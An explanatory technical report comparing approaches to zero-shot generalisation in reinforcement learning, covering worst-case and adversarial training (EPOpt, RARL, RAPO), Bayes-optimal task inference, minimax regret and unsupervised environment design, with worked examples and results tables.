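# Zero-shot generalisation in reinforcement learning: worst-case training, inferred task representations and in-context transformer policies compared

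## What zero-shot generalisation means and how it is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have mostly tested agents in the environment they were trained in, such as the same Atari game or simulated walking robot. These tests do not show how well an agent handles a changed environment. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite evidence in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such agents do badly in slightly altered versions of their environment, and often fail when only the random seed that initialises it changes.

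Zero-shot generalisation means acting well in an environment that training did not include, without further updates to the network's weights. It is useful in practice because current algorithms need too many attempts, and take too many risks, to learn from scratch on a real machine, so developers train in simulation and need the result to carry over. It also reduces safety checking, since an agent with fixed weights needs one round of checks, while an agent that keeps learning would need a new round after every update.

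Three approaches aim to provide zero-shot generalisation. Worst-case training produces a single policy that performs well even in the hardest environments within a chosen range. Task inference uses recent experience to build a compact description of the current environment, which guides the policy's actions. In-context reinforcement learning pretrains a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, which then adapts using a record of its own actions and rewards. The approaches differ mainly in what they assume the agent can find out about its new environment, and when.

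### A single environment

Researchers model one environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) uses the example of a smart thermostat. Each state in the set S describes everything relevant about the building at one moment, such as its room temperatures. The set of actions A contains the heating settings. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function R gives the agent reward for keeping the building close to the target temperature. The distribution p₀ gives the probability of each starting state for an episode, which is one run from start to finish. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

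A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], so the value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Many learning algorithms train a neural network so that its value estimates satisfy this equation more closely.

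In a single MDP with a fully visible state, some fixed rule from current state to action does as well as any policy that also remembers its past. Much of the difficulty of generalisation arises because this is no longer true when it is uncertain which environment the agent is in.

### A family of environments

A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs indexed by a task parameter θ, which many papers call the "context". *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a form in which all members share the same states and actions, while the transitions, rewards and starting states depend on θ. The environment draws θ from a distribution p(θ) at the start of an episode and normally holds it fixed until the episode ends. For the thermostat, changing the target from 22 to 18 °C alters the reward, and moving from a house to an office block alters the physics,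 so either change gives a new θ.

Generalisation enters with a split between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues pose the problem by choosing two sets of task parameters, Θ_train and Θ_test. The learning algorithm may interact only with environments from Θ_train, and the quantity it should maximise is

J(π) = the expected return of π, averaged over θ in Θ_test.

Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, is the usual example. In the standard protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on the full distribution of levels. Here θ is the random seed that generates each level.

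Whether the agent can observe θ makes a large difference. In the grid world used in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023), the starting state shows the agent's position, the goal and the doorways, which is enough to identify the task. A payload's mass or a surface's friction is not visible in this way. If a low-dimensional hidden θ affects only the dynamics, the family is a hidden-parameter MDP, the standard setting for task inference.

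The rest of this report uses a small example with a hidden θ. A robot has to cross a floor that is dry with probability 0.8 and otherwise icy, and the two look alike. Running returns 10 on a dry floor and −10 on ice. Walking returns 4 on both. The robot can also test the floor first, which lowers the return by 1 and reveals the surface, and then run or walk accordingly.

| Policy | Dry floor | Icy floor | Average return |
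|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 |
| Walk | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test first | 9 | 3 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 |
| Full knowledge of the floor | 10 | 4 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 |

The last row is an upper bound, since the robot could follow that policy only if someone told it what the surface is.

### Why a hidden task makes the problem partially observable

The robot may see its own position perfectly and still lack the one fact that determines what it should do. This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the true state. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers training agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, defines the true state as the pair of the task and the ordinary state. The observation contains the ordinary state, the previous action and the previous reward. It includes the reward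 because, when the goal is unknown, the reward may be the only evidence of what the goal is.

By the general theory of POMDPs, the best policy depends either on the whole history (the states, actions and rewards so far) or on a summary that keeps everything relevant in it, such as the probability distribution over tasks given the history. In a toy example from Biedenkapp, θ and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both values of θ are equally likely, a policy that sees only the current state earns an average reward of one half, however long it trains.

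Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed that the same problem arises even when nothing is hidden from the agent. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a map that shows the enclosure unambiguously, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo. Standard training teaches the robot to read maps, because it can learn the training zoos' maps and read them perfectly. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking is the better policy, although it was worse in every training zoo.

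In a version of this experiment with pictures, the agent sees an image of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A right guess ends the episode, and a wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and brings up the same image again. A standard deep Q-network learned to give one label for each image, so when it mislabelled an unfamiliar image, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two simple variants matched its training performance and did better on new images. One guessed at random after a first wrong answer, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

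With two candidate labels, one with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent that always names the likelier label finishes immediately in 80% of episodes and never finishes the rest. An agent with memory that starts with the likelier label and switches after a miss makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory cannot switch, since every step looks the same to it, so it does best by choosing at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose labels in proportion to the square root of their probabilities, here two thirds and one third. It then eventually finishes every episode but, ignoring discounting, makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, four times as many as the agent with memory.

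They call the general problem the epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge rather than chance in the environment. Many candidate environments are consistent with the training data, each with some probability. Every episode of the epistemic POMDP draws one candidate according to these probabilities, without revealing which. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, so the same policy is best in both. The condition on the prior is demanding, because developers are not given the right prior over unseen environments.

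The policy that generalises best may therefore take actions that are sub-optimal in every candidate environment. Testing the floor, for example, earns 9 where running would earn 10, and 3 where walking would earn 4. An algorithm that works out the ideal behaviour for each floor separately and then blends the results would never find this action.

Ghosh and colleagues' 2021 experiments give encouraging but narrow support. They trained four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. They tested the combined policy on four Procgen games, chosen because earlier work had found a large drop in performance from training to test levels. It clearly beat PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's test return fell during training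 until it was worse than at the start, and the combined policy avoided this. They describe their method as a crude approximation to the epistemic POMDP, so the results support their explanation of why generalisation is hard more than they show that the method solves the problem.

### The ideal: acting on a belief

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for acting under this kind of uncertainty that is exact in principle, then proposes a neural approximation to it. In the exact method, the agent keeps a belief, b_t(θ) = p(θ | history up to step t), and updates it by Bayes' rule after every transition. Adding the belief to the ordinary state gives a new, fully observable decision process called the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which has states (s_t, b_t) and averages rewards and transitions under the current belief. An optimal policy for this MDP is Bayes-optimal, meaning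 that no other policy without advance knowledge of θ has a higher expected return under the prior.

The robot's initial belief that the floor is dry is 0.8. At that belief, running has an expected return of 6, walking 4 and testing 7.8, so a Bayes-optimal robot tests. The result moves the belief to 1, in which case the robot runs, or to 0, in which case it walks. If the penalty for testing were 3 instead of 1, testing would have an expected return of 5.8 and the robot would run without testing. As Zintgraf and colleagues write, a Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty only insofar as that raises its return within the time available.

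The Bayes-optimal policy can't achieve a higher return than the full-knowledge policy, and the gap between them, 7.8 against 8.8, is exactly the return lost to the test. In a grid world with an unknown goal and episodes of 15 steps, Zintgraf and colleagues found that the Bayes-optimal agent matched a fully informed one from the second episode. Posterior sampling, which takes less computation, needed six episodes. Under this rule, the agent guesses one goal position, goes there and guesses again.

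Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for realistic problems. The form of the true dynamics is usually unknown, the exact belief update is often intractable, and planning over all possible future beliefs is intractable even with a perfect update. Task inference and in-context transformers both approximate this policy. Task inference uses an explicit substitute for the belief, while in-context transformers use whatever representation the network learns to form from the raw history.

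### Domain randomisation, the common baseline

Domain randomisation trains one policy on randomly drawn environments and maximises its average return. Roboticists hope that, with enough variety in the simulator's frictions, masses and textures, the real world will look like another variation. Biedenkapp objects that the policy usually cannot tell which environment it is in, so it learns behaviour that works on average but is often sub-optimal in each one. The choice of p(θ) is also critical, because a distribution that mixes environments with opposite demands, as in the toy case with the matching bits, leaves nothing to learn.

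The objection applies to the policy more than to the objective. A Bayes-optimal policy with p(θ) as its prior maximises the same objective, the average return over θ drawn from p(θ). On the example floor, a robot trained by domain randomisation with a policy that can only run or walk will learn to run, for an average return of 6. If the policy also has a memory and a way of testing the floor, the optimum rises to 7.8 under the same objective. So when a paper reports that an adaptive method beat domain randomisation, it is worth checking whether the baseline had a memory.

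### Three senses of "zero-shot"

Memory helps only if the policy has data from the new environment to remember, and papers that use the term "zero-shot" differ in how much of that data a policy may have.

In the strict sense, zero-shot generalisation allows no extra training in, or data from, the test environments, and Kirk and colleagues exclude from their survey any method that uses either. A policy trained for the worst case can meet this standard, since it needs only the current state. On the example floor, such a policy has to choose between 6 and 4.

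A looser sense allows the policy to use data it gathers during the current episode, while it is being scored. The formal definition by Kirk and colleagues allows this, since it covers policies that read the history of the episode, and they state that adaptation within a single episode is legitimate. Jeen likewise asks for a policy that copes within its first episode of deployment. Task inference needs at least this looser sense, unless someone supplies the identifying data beforehand. On the floor, it makes a score of 7.8 possible.

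In the loosest sense, the policy's weights are frozen, but it may have several episodes in the new environment, or a prompt of transitions from the new task that someone else supplies before it acts. This is the usual setting for in-context transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence, here of states, actions and rewards, and computes each output by weighing the items against one another. Its input has a fixed maximum length, so a long history must be trimmed selectively or compressed to fit. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy's input starts empty and gains one transition per step, and the policy adapts only through these added transitions. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, also allow demonstrations, task descriptions and retrieved memories as input, as long as the weights stay fixed and the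 input contains evidence that changes later decisions.

The tutorial on meta-reinforcement learning defines a trial as H episodes in one environment, where the first K episodes, the "shots", do not count towards the score. Suppose the floor stays the same throughout a trial. With K = 0, the robot loses one point to a test in the first episode and then knows the surface, so it averages 8.8 − 1/H per episode, which is 7.8 for a single episode and 8.6 for five. With one free episode, or a prompt that reveals the surface, it scores 8.8 from the first episode that counts. The same robot on the same floor can therefore score 6, 7.8 or 8.8, all under the heading of zero-shot generalisation, and a comparison between two methods means little unless both had the same allowance.

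### Scores and test sets

The choice of score matters as much. On the example floor, testing first has the highest average return (7.8), followed by running (6) and walking (4). Worst-case return, the score in the least favourable environment, is highest for walking (4), followed by testing first (3) and running (−10). These numbers illustrate Biedenkapp's complaint about worst-case training, which here favours walking even though testing first has a higher average return. Regret, the shortfall from the best return achievable in each environment, ranks the policies in a third order.

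Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training environments minus that on the test environments. Kirk and colleagues point out that this measure is flawed because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. They recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

The position of the test environments relative to the training range also matters. Interpolation means testing inside the range of task parameters that training covered, and extrapolation means testing outside it. Jeen trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation). When several parameters vary, there is an intermediate case in which familiar values appear in an unfamiliar combination, such as a heavy body on a rough floor after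 training that paired heavy bodies with smooth floors and light bodies with rough ones. Experimenters cannot separate these cases in Procgen, because random seeds provide no scale on which one level lies between two others. They can vary only the number of training levels.

Even with a proper scale, whether a test lies inside or outside the training range depends on how the agent's inputs describe the world. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained world models, networks that predict the next state, in one room of a four-room grid and tested them without any update in the other rooms, where actions had the same effects. They measured the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of prediction error in a new room to error in training, so 1 means a tenfold increase. When the input gave the agent's position in global coordinates, a new room was a large extrapolation, and errors rose with distance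 from the coordinates seen in training. When it gave distances to nearby obstacles, a new room was hardly a change, and errors stayed much more stable. An input with both fell in between. Mesbah and Wu call the distance input an optimistic reference because they designed it to be less sensitive to such moves. The layout also changed with the location, which accounts for some of the error.

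## Training for the worst case

In worst-case training, the developer specifies a range of environments (the uncertainty set) and looks for the policy with the highest return in the least favourable one. The method doesn't consider how likely each environment is.

The main attraction of worst-case training is that it guarantees a minimum return in every environment in the set. If a policy earns at least 4 in the worst environment, it earns at least 4 in all the others, however often each occurs. The developer therefore needs no prior over unseen environments, whereas the epistemic POMDP gives the right answer only if its prior is correct. The policy also needs no data from the new environment, which matters for a robot that could fall over before gathering enough evidence to adapt.

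The worst-case guarantee covers only the specified set of environments, and *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that earlier methods assume the developer has specified this set well. The guarantee also requires an exact solution, which deep learning can only approximate.

### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP has the usual states, actions and rewards, but its transition probabilities are uncertain. For each state s and action a, the set U(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the developer considers possible. An imagined opponent, known in this literature as nature, picks from these sets so as to make the agent's return as low as possible. The agent wants the policy that does best against this opponent:

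max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P), where J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under transition probabilities P.

Let V(s) be the best return the agent can secure from state s. Suppose it takes action a. Nature picks a distribution P from U(s, a), the agent collects the reward r, and the next state s′ comes from P. From s′ onwards the agent can secure V(s′), by the definition of V. Nature picks P to make the total as small as possible, and the agent picks the action that leaves the largest total after nature has done so:

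V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [r + γ E_P V(s′)]

The ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy is the special case in which each U(s, a) contains a single distribution.

This derivation assumes that nature's choice at (s, a) does not restrict its later choices, because only then can the agent count on exactly V(s′) from s′ onwards. This assumption, called rectangularity, means that nature chooses separately for every state and action. The full uncertainty set is then the product of the individual sets, as a rectangle is the product of its two sides.

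### What rectangularity gains and costs

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because the algorithm can work on one state at a time. It starts with any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Taking a minimum or a maximum never widens the gap between two guesses, and the factor γ shrinks it, so guesses that differ by at most d differ by at most γd after one round. Every starting guess therefore converges to the same V. Without rectangularity, a single set of physics must apply to the whole problem. The worst choice at one state depends on what happens at all the others, so the algorithm can no longer handle each state separately.

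The same assumption also implies that a policy that looks only at the current state can do as well as any policy that remembers its past. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, credit these results to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

Worst-case training can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a robot carries a payload of unknown but constant mass up a ramp and down the other side. With a heavy payload, the robot loses 3 points on the way up and none on the way down. With a light one, it loses none on the way up and 3 on the way down, because the payload swings. The total loss is 3 points with any real payload, but a rectangular opponent can make the payload heavy on the way up and light on the way down, for a total loss of 6. If a flat detour loses 4 points, the robust policy takes it, even though the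 robot would never lose more than 3 on the ramp.

Rectangularity also makes it pointless to identify the environment. On the example floor, a robot that tests the surface loses a point, and even if it finds the surface dry, it has learned nothing it can rely on, because nature may still make the next step icy. Memory therefore has no value in the theory. By contrast, when the task parameter is hidden but fixed, the best policy depends on the history.

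Some uncertainty, such as gusts of wind, can change from one moment to the next, as a rectangular set allows. But the mass of a payload or the friction of a floor usually stays the same for a whole episode, and Kim and Sreenath point out that this kind of variation is weaker than what a rectangular set allows.

### EPOpt: training on the worst fraction

Deep-learning methods replace the exact minimum with an objective they can estimate from simulator samples. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) keeps a probability distribution over environments but maximises the average return over only the worst fraction α of them, a quantity called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). When α = 1, this is the ordinary average, as in domain randomisation, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case.

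In the floor example, where floors are dry with probability 0.8, the worst half of a running robot's outcomes consists of all the icy floors (probability 0.2) and some of the dry ones (0.3). The robot's CVaR at α = 0.5 is therefore (0.2 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 2.

| Fraction α | Run | Walk | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 6 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | −10 | 4 | 3 |

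Testing first is the best policy until α falls below 0.24, when walking becomes best. A moderate α therefore protects the robot against bad floors while still having it test which floor it is on.

Each iteration of EPOpt has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of simulated environments. Rajeswaran and colleagues used 240 versions of a one-legged hopping robot, with different values for torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.
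2. Run the current policy for one episode in each.
3. Find the return that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. With α = 0.1, this leaves 24 episodes.
4. Update the policy on those episodes only, with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which makes actions that led to high returns more likely.

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training was unstable when they used a small α from the start. A policy improves partly by repeating its successes, and the filter discards them. They therefore began with α = 1 and lowered it later, after 100 of 200 iterations in their comparison of different fractions.

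EPOpt departs slightly from its CVaR objective because it ranks single episodes instead of ranking environments by their expected return. An unlucky start in an easy environment can therefore count as a hard case. In the hopper experiments, training on a smaller fraction of the episodes, those with the lowest returns, narrowed the spread of returns and slightly lowered the average return.

### RARL: training against an adversary

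EPOpt needs a list of the physical parameters that might vary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) argued that no developer can list them all, and that differences between simulated and real physics act on a robot much like extra forces. For example, higher friction than expected resembles a force at the contact points that opposes the motion. The paper's method, RARL, trains a second agent to apply such forces.

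The robot's policy (the protagonist) and the adversary both see the state and act at every step. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. The adversary can push only at chosen points, such as both feet of a simulated walker or the single foot of a hopper. The protagonist learns for some iterations while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then the adversary learns against the fixed protagonist, and the cycle repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that faces a fixed opponent can overfit to it.

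Pinto and colleagues connect adversarial training to CVaR. An adversary that seeks low returns steers training towards the worst episodes, and its maximum force plays the role of α, with more force corresponding to a smaller and worse fraction of episodes. RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning when the maximum force is zero, and the protagonist learns nothing when the force is too great for it to do the task at all.

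RARL had a higher average return than the same learning algorithm without an adversary on four simulated robots, even when nothing disturbed the robots at test time. The comparison used 50 policies per task, so the difference is unlikely to come from lucky random seeds.

Later work has questioned RARL's stability. RARL looks for an equilibrium in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that this equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find with deep networks, because neither player faces a smooth problem with a single optimum.

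In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which states a simulated walking robot spent its time in during adversarial training. In a sample of 50,000 training steps, the robot was often low, tilted and almost stationary because the adversary kept knocking it over, and a fallen robot can learn little about walking. They added a risk term R(s) to the adversary's objective, which becomes −(r + R(s)). R(s) grows as the robot nears a fall, for example when its torso drops below a threshold height, so the adversary loses reward by keeping the robot there. On the walking task, over five random seeds, this gave higher and steadier returns than training with an adversary that ignored risk. An adversary that pushed harder in risky states made training much worse.

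Many algorithms train two value networks and use the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. Wu and colleagues also found that the two estimates differ more under attack, which makes the lower one too pessimistic. They add a penalty on the difference, scaled to the size of the values.

### RAPO: a budget for the worst case

Kim and Sreenath object that a trained adversary, or a finite sample of environments, searches only part of the uncertainty set, so the real worst case may lie between the samples. Their method, RAPO, starts from the set of all next-state distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence ε of the simulator's distribution P̂. KL divergence is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

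Searching this set directly would mean searching over infinitely many distributions. A standard result in convex optimisation turns the search into a problem with one unknown number, η:

min over P of E_P[V] = max over η ≥ 0 of { −(1/η) log E_P̂[e^(−ηV)] − ε/η }

The expectation on the right uses only P̂, so ordinary simulator samples are enough to estimate it. The number η, which Kim and Sreenath call the dual temperature, sets how heavily the calculation weights bad outcomes. The worst distribution is P̂ with each outcome's probability multiplied by e^(−ηV) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

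The running robot's outcomes are worth 10 (probability 0.8) and −10 (probability 0.2). At η ≈ 0.07, the weighting makes them equally likely, and the expected value falls from 6 to 0. This shift has a KL divergence of 0.22, so it is the worst case for a budget of ε = 0.22. The strict worst case, which assumes ice for certain, would need a budget of 1.61. A budget of only 0.028 lowers the value of running to 4, the same as walking. Raising the budget from 0 to 1.61 therefore moves training gradually from the average case to the strict worst case.

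The best η depends on the state and action, and solving for it every time is slow, so RAPO trains a small network, AdvNet, to predict it. RAPO then corrects the prediction to keep the distribution within budget. The corrected η gives a pessimistic estimate of the next state's value, which RAPO uses instead of the usual estimate to train the value network. Small errors in η matter little because the best η maximises a smooth function, which is nearly flat at its peak. An error of size δ therefore changes the value by at most a constant times δ².

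The second part of RAPO reweights whole environments. It keeps K copies of the simulator with different physical parameters and scores each copy k by h_k, the average value of the states that the current policy reaches there. It then samples copy k with a probability proportional to ρ(k) e^(−βh_k), where ρ(k) is its original probability and β is a second temperature with its own KL budget. This samples harder copies more often, but every copy can still be sampled.

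Under this second mechanism, the agent can still identify the task, because the probability of each environment changes but the physics stays fixed during an episode. In the icy floor example, if an opponent can only change the probability of ice before the episode begins, testing the floor first remains the best policy until the budget reaches about 0.93, where the probability of ice is 0.83.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated walker, scaling its mass, inertia, friction or motor torque to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO stayed close to PPO, the standard algorithm, trained without any protection. Outside that range, PPO's return collapsed, while RAPO's declined only modestly. Domain randomisation delayed the drop in return, RARL was unstable, and EPOpt was cautious. Removing either AdvNet or the reweighting from RAPO weakened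 its results, and removing both caused the steepest decline.

They also simulated a small drone that carries a payload on a cable along a set path. Training used payloads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The hard test used 0.5 kg and 1 m, with disturbances from a range twice as large as in training.

| Measure | PPO | PPO with domain randomisation | EPOpt | RARL | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
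| Tracking error, training conditions (cm) | 7.5 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Tracking error, hard test (cm) | 18.2 | 14.6 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Crashes, hard test | 40% | 12% | 16% | 25% | 0% |

In the first row, caution makes EPOpt and RARL track worse than plain PPO, while RAPO tracks almost as well as PPO. The crash figures are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath state that they come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can only give multiples of 5%, so 12% and 16% must have some other basis. If RAPO did fly 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%. The error figures leave out crashed flights, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they should.

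The experiments also do not match the theory closely. Payload mass and cable length stayed fixed within each episode, while a rectangular set lets the physics change at every step. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge this and add that the random pushes on the drone come closer to the theory.

### Minimax return or minimax regret

The usual objection to worst-case training is that it makes policies too cautious. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) write in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a robust policy may sacrifice performance in many environments to avoid failing in a few. In their tests, EPOpt beat ordinary training only in some settings.

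On the example floor, a robot that maximises its worst-case return always walks, even though four floors in five are dry.

A worse problem arises if the set contains an environment that no policy can solve. Suppose we add a flooded floor on which every policy scores −10. Every policy's worst-case return is now −10, so the objective no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. An adversary that designs environments will find such floors quickly, because an impossible task is the most reliable way to lower the return.

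Worst-case training can score each policy by its worst-case regret, where regret is how far the policy's return falls short of the best achievable in that environment. The best achievable return is 10 on a dry floor and 4 on ice.

| Policy | Regret on a dry floor | Regret on ice | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Walk | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Test first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To minimise its largest regret, a policy should test first. The flooded floor does not affect this choice, because every policy gets −10 there and so has a regret of 0.

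However, minimax regret gives up one advantage of worst-case training, because the policy it selects here uses data from the current episode. If the robot had no way to test, its best policy on this measure would be to run in 30% of episodes and walk in the rest, with a largest regret of 4.2. Low regret across a varied set of environments therefore often requires the agent to work out which one it is in, and a policy without memory cannot do that when the environments look alike.

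Minimax regret can also lead to a lower average return, because it still does not depend on how likely each environment is. Suppose the test deducts 4 points instead of 1. Testing then has a regret of 4 on both floors. If the robot instead chose at random between running and walking, its worst-case regret would be at least 4.2, so it tests. Its average return is 4.8, compared with 6 if it always ran.

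### Unsupervised environment design

Unsupervised environment design turns minimax regret into a training method. A teacher chooses the environments, which this literature calls levels, and a student learns to act in them. The teacher looks for levels where the student's regret is high:

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

In principle this produces a curriculum. Regret is low both on levels the student has mastered and on impossible ones, so the levels with high regret are those it could solve but does not yet.

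In theory, if the student and teacher reach an equilibrium, the student's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) add in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that, under certain conditions on the reward, this student can solve every solvable level.

The stronger claim follows from two bounds on regret. Suppose some policy solves every solvable level, and that success always gives a return between S_min and S_max while failure gives at most F_max. That policy's regret is at most S_max − S_min on any solvable level, while a policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least S_min − F_max there. If the first bound is smaller than the second, a policy with the smallest worst-case regret must solve every solvable level.

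This condition is hard to meet. In the maze game that Mead and colleagues use, the reward for success ranges from 0.1 to 1, depending on speed, and the reward for failure is 0. Success rewards therefore differ by up to 0.9, while the lowest is only 0.1 above failure, so this argument gives no guarantee for that game. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that training will reach the equilibrium.

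PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, was the first method of this kind. It trains a teacher, a student (or protagonist) and an antagonist that learns on the same levels as the student. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the student's, which serves as an estimate of regret. The teacher gains nothing from an impossible level, because the antagonist fails it too. PAIRED can fail when the antagonist is no better than the student. Mead and colleagues found that it did extremely badly in a maze where the goal sits behind a locked door. They explain that the antagonist had never learned to use the key either, so the teacher got no reward for building levels that needed it.

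Prioritised level replay, or PLR, does without a trained teacher. It generates levels at random, scores each one with an estimate of regret, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. At each iteration it either tries new levels or replays stored ones. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the replay rule:

P(level) = (1 − τ) × (share by score rank) + τ × (share by time since last replay)

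The second term keeps scores from becoming outdated as the student improves. Mead and colleagues set τ to 0.3 and used a buffer of 8,000 levels. A later method, ACCEL, also edits high-scoring levels, for instance by moving a wall, and scores the edited versions.

Worst-case training has its greatest advantage over domain randomisation when most random levels are impossible. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) paired random instructions with random mazes, so the instructions often referred to objects missing from the maze. Agents trained by domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems, while those trained with PLR or ACCEL solved far more. ACCEL's lead over PLR was largest on the hardest problems, as measured by the CVaR of the solve rate.

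### The trouble with estimating regret

None of these methods computes regret. The definition includes the return of the best policy for each level, and finding that policy means solving the level first. For thousands of levels that would cost far more than training the student. The methods therefore rely on proxies, and two have been standard:

- **Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC)** takes the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the student's current value estimates, averaged over the episode. It fails on levels that the student has never done well on, because the highest return is then low as well.
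- **Positive value loss (PVL)** averages the amounts by which the student did better than its value estimates predicted, and counts disappointments as zero. Mead and colleagues remark that rewarding pleasant surprises seems an odd way to find levels the student is bad at.

Mitsides and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Rutherford and co-authors that both proxies correlate poorly with learnability. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on the level. It is highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time, and 0 for levels the student always or never solves. Rutherford and co-authors chose levels directly by learnability and often got better results. PLR's success is therefore not good evidence for minimax regret, since its scores may be tracking something other than regret.

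Mead and colleagues tried to improve the regret estimate with Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). Suppose the student's value estimate at the start of a level is 0.3. Partway through, the student reaches a state next to the goal worth 0.8, then wanders off and fails. If the level is deterministic, a better policy could repeat the same moves up to that point and collect about 0.8, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5. MNA averages such gaps over the episode. It scores any level the student has never solved as zero, because an overoptimistic value estimate could otherwise make impossible levels look promising.

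A new teacher, DEGen, builds the maze while the student explores it, filling in only the squares that come into view. The teacher can then learn which of its choices caused the student trouble, whereas earlier teachers received a single reward for a whole level.

The table shows the share of hand-designed test levels that the students solved without further training. The plain and key mazes had eight test levels each, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban had twenty. Each figure is an average over eight training runs.

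| Method | Plain maze | Maze with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Learnability sampling | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

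In the key maze, the choice of proxy mattered more than the choice between PLR and ACCEL. PLR did worse than domain randomisation with either of the old proxies, and much better with MNA. The ranking changed in Sokoban, where ACCEL with MaxMC did more than twice as well as ACCEL with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC suits games in which most solvable random levels are already hard, so favouring the easier ones does no harm, but they did not test this separately. Learnability sampling, the best of the older methods in the plain maze, almost completely failed in Sokoban.

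DEGen's advantage appeared as the training mazes grew. When training used 21 × 21 key mazes instead of 13 × 13, DEGen solved 80% of the test levels, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, with all three using MNA. At 17 × 17 it roughly matched PLR, at 78% to 77%. It also took about four times as long to train.

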